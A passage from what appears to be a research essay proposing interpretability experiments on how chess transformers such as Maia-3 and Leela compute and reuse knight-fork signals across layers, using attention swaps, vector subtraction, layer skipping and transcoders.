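and the last term carries the rating wherever the head attends. The experimenter can avoid this by swapping only the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and letting the head compute the rest from the 2500 run. This misses any change in what the heads carry, so it's worth doing both swaps.

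Gupta and colleagues did something very similar with two successive training stages of the same language model. They gave each version the attention weights that the other produced on the same prompt, in six middle layers, and measured how far this moved its behaviour towards the other's:

$$M = \frac{Y_{\text{swapped}} - Y_{\text{own}}}{Y_{\text{donor}} - Y_{\text{own}}}$$

The result was between 0.61 and 0.73 in two families of models. For Maia-3, $Y$ could be the effect of removing L5H2. Suppose that effect is 1.0 at a rating of 2500 and 0.2 at 700, and inserting early attention from 700 lowers the effect at 2500 to 0.9. Then $M$ would be 0.125, and little of the increase in the later head's effect would come from where the early heads attend.

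Gupta and colleagues first used random layers as controls, but some of these changed the behaviour just as much because they included a layer with an important later head. With new controls that avoided such layers, $M$ stayed below 0.3. In Maia-3, leaving out layers 0 to 2, 5 and 7 leaves only layers 3, 4 and 6 as possible controls, so researchers would have to compare small groups of heads instead of whole layers.

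Mixing activations from two runs can also hurt performance by itself. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a small transformer that classifies particle jets. Transplanting the output of any one of four heads made the model perform worse, apparently because each head's output only worked in combination with what an earlier head had written. Vaidvanathan and colleagues find that interactions grow with the distance between the two activations, which is a reason to start with neighbouring ratings. The step from 700 to 800 is a good choice because it moves the centre of mass more than any other step.

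If the swap does nothing, that still won't refute early reuse, since the shallow layers may compute the same features at every rating.

### Forks that are not the move to play

This is the most important experiment. The studies of Maia-3 measure the score of the forking move itself, and for that score it is of little use for later layers to do more with the fork than pass it on. Further processing is useful when the fork matters to the choice of a different move.

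Another position keeps the black knight on e4, White's queen on d3 and White's king on h1, but it is White's turn. A black pawn on f5 protects the knight, a white pawn on h2 replaces the bishop, and a white rook on c1 has a clear path to f1. Black threatens to fork the king and queen by moving the knight to f2. White can prevent this by moving the rook to f1, where it covers f2.

The useful thing about this position is that neither threat calls for a defence by itself. If the knight could only give check on f2, White would lose nothing. If it could only attack the queen, White could wait and move the queen afterwards. White needs the rook move because the two come together. Litman's four boards work here too, since deleting the queen or moving the king leaves the rook move legal. With invented logits for that move:

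| What Black threatens on f2 | If the threats just add | If the network combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Check only | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Queen attack only | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Both | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| **Interaction** | **0** | **1.8** |

A network can do well at choosing forking moves by adding up the threats. Adding them works poorly for defending against forks, so a network that defends reliably has to combine them in some other way somewhere in its layers.

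The policy head scores the rook move from the vectors of c1 and f1 alone, so anything the network computes on f2 affects that score only if a later attention sublayer moves it to another square. In Maia-3, a fork signal that first forms on f2 during layer 7 is too late to affect the rook move. To find when the network passes the signal on, the experimenter can replace the vector of f2, one layer at a time, with the one from a board without the fork. Once the replacement stops lowering the rook move's score, the network has already moved the information elsewhere. If this happens around layer 3 or 4, later layers can still use it to work out which defence is best, but almost no computation remains for this if f2 still matters just before layer 7's attention.

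The other version of the experiment uses positions where the network has to prepare its own fork. For example, White's rook on f1 might guard f2, and Black could lure it away with a sacrifice and then fork with the knight on f2. Leela is the better network for this because it is trained on search results. Researchers could repeat Jenner and colleagues' patching experiment on puzzles whose third move is a royal fork, and compare the results with those from puzzles where the same piece wins material in some other way.

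A negative result from the defensive version would be hard to interpret. Maia-3's input always shows the board from the perspective of the side to move, so an opponent's knight is encoded differently from the player's own, and the network may process the two separately. A positive result could come from a crude rule that a king and queen shouldn't stand a knight's move from the same empty square. Placing Black's knight where it can't reach f2 would test for that rule. Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions, so it might defend only because the knight has just arrived on e4. Using the same edited board for all eight positions in the input removes this clue.

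### Erasing the fork and watching for repairs

Replacing the vector of f2 removes the check and the queen attack along with the fork. To remove only the combination, Litman's formula can be applied to vectors instead of logits. With $x$ for the vector of the landing square after some layer,

$$d = x_{\text{fork}} - x_{\text{check}} - x_{\text{queen}} + x_{\text{neither}}$$

If the layer has only recorded the two threats separately, $d$ is close to zero. At the input, $d$ is exactly zero because f2 is empty on all four boards. The first layer where $d$ is clearly different from zero and points in a consistent direction across many positions may contain a fork signal. Subtracting $d$ from $x_{\text{fork}}$ gives the vector that f2 would have if the threats only added up.

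After this subtraction, for example in layer 2, the forward pass continues and the experimenter measures $d$ again in every later layer. If $d$ stays near zero and the network stops defending against the fork, the later layers relied on the early signal. If the network still defends as before even though $d$ stays near zero, the defence did not depend on that signal. The result is harder to interpret if $d$ returns in a later layer.

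Language models often compensate when a component is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for single heads by comparing what a head contributes directly to the output with what the model loses when the head is removed. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.4, the rest of the network has repaired 0.6. Across a million tokens of text, Pythia-1B partly repaired the loss of many heads in its later layers.

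A fork signal that returns in layer 5 shows that layer 5 can compute forks from simpler information, but not that it does so when the early signal is intact. *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether to attribute the behavior to the original component or its replacement, and whether such repair happens to features. This experiment would test the second question. To check whether layer 5 normally computes forks, one could measure how much it adds along $d$ in an undamaged run. If it adds as much as in the damaged run, it was computing the fork anyway and the early signal was redundant.

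Finding the heads that do the repair requires another test. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes one for language models, which makes chosen heads spread their attention evenly over all the tokens available to them, so that they no longer select any. In Maia-3, each square would get a weight of 1/64. If flattening attention in the layer 5 heads stops $d$ from returning, the repair depends on those heads.

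The subtraction might miss part of the fork signal, in which case the apparent repair would be the remainder growing. A new probe trained directly after the subtraction, in the same layer, would show whether any of the signal remains, provided its comparison boards include single threats. The rescaling steps can also make $d$ slightly different from zero even if the network only adds threats.

### Skipping layers

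Skipping a layer and measuring how much the later ones change is quick to do in chess. Maia-3 has 28 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and Leela has 105. Since the whole-vector measure of Csordás and colleagues can miss a small fork signal, it would be better to measure the change along $d$. If $\Delta_l$ is what layer $l$ adds to the vector of f2, and $\bar\Delta_l$ is what it adds when layer $s$ is missing, then

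$$E_d(s \to l) = \frac{\lvert d\cdot(\Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l)\rvert}{\lvert d\cdot\Delta_l\rvert}$$

Suppose layer 5 adds a vector of length 10, of which 0.5 lies along $d$, and skipping layer 2 removes exactly that part. The whole-vector measure is 0.05, but $E_d$ is 1. (Where a layer adds almost nothing along $d$, the ratio is meaningless, so those pairs have to be left out.)

The experimenter can also skip an earlier layer only on the squares of the queen and king and measure the change on f2. This shows whether f2 depends on what that layer computed about the targets, such as whether the queen is protected.

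Skipping a layer should have some effect under every account, because a network that hasn't encoded the pieces properly can't find a fork. The effect should therefore be compared with the effect on edited boards that contain one threat. Removing one of eight layers also disrupts a network far more than removing one of eighty, and the later layers may fail simply because their input is unlike anything in training. Replacing the layer's contribution with its average over many positions would be less disruptive. Even so, the experiment is mainly a way to choose which connections to test by path patching.

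### Following a fork unit through the layers

The transcoder that Monroe and colleagues trained covers only layers 3 and 4, partly because of limited computing power. It has a separate set of output weights for each pair of reading and writing layers, so two layers need three sets and eight layers need 36. At the same proportions, a transcoder for all of the largest Maia-3 would need about 370 million weights, while the network itself has 79 million. A transcoder for the 5-million-parameter version would be much more manageable, at about 23 million weights, and Litman has already studied that version's heads.

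The experimenter would first compute the interaction of each unit's activations over the four boards to find units that respond to the combination. Each such unit's output weights show which layers it writes to. The experimenter would then remove the unit's contribution from the real network and record which later units change, as Lin and colleagues did in Leela, to find where the network reads it. If removing a fork unit in layer 2 altered defensive units in layers 4 to 6, that would be very strong evidence for early reuse. If only units in layer 7 pass the interaction test, the late-computation account looks more plausible.

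A cross-layer transcoder can make features appear to be computed earlier than they are, because its training favors using few active units. If layers 3, 4 and 5 each strengthen the same signal, training favors one unit that reads in layer 3 and writes to all three layers over three separate units. The work of layers 4 and 5 then appears to start in layer 3. Training a separate transcoder for each layer and comparing the results would reveal this. The cross-layer transcoder also covers only MLPs. If an attention head combines the features, as L5H5 might, the transcoder will show the result one sublayer later, so the experiment would also need the attention units of Lin and colleagues.

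### Training networks that differ in strength

Changing the rating input can't test Griffiths's prediction, and comparing the three sizes of Maia-3 can't test the effect of depth because all three have eight layers. Both tests need new networks, but small ones take little compute to train. Monroe and colleagues took about four days on a single A100 processor to train an eight-layer network with 4 million parameters to imitate Leela's search.

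Saving copies throughout such a run would give a series of networks with the same design and increasing strength. The experimenter can measure their strength by having them play each other, then find the first layer in each copy where $d$ becomes consistent, or where a probe can distinguish a fork from a single threat. On Griffiths's argument, that layer should move towards the input as the network gets stronger. Several runs from different random starting points would show how much the layer varies by chance.

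The second comparison is between networks of different depth. Suppose the fork signal first appears in layer 2 or layer 5 of an eight-layer network, depending on which account is right. A version with 16 layers could then do one of three things:

| What happens to the added layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| They come after the fork and can use it | Layer 2 | Layer 2 |
| The same computation spreads over more layers | Layer 2 | Layer 5 |
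| The fork stays close to the output | Layer 5 | Layer 13 |

The middle row matches what Csordás and colleagues found when they compared a shallow and a deep language model. This result would count against the idea that a network uses extra depth to build on tactical features, even though the fork signal still appears early.

Training separate networks on the games of weak and strong players, which Monroe and colleagues already sort into 22 rating bands, is a poor way to get networks of different strength. A network that predicts beginners well has to distinguish the forks they see from the ones they miss, and may need to detect the fork in both cases. Copies saved during a single training run are also hard to compare, because an early copy encodes everything less clearly. A probe with a fixed standard of accuracy will therefore find the fork in a later layer of that copy even if the computation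 happens in the same place. Simpler features, such as a single check, can serve as a comparison. If the check and the fork move towards the input together, the network has only come to encode features more clearly overall. Griffiths's prediction requires the fork to move further than the check.
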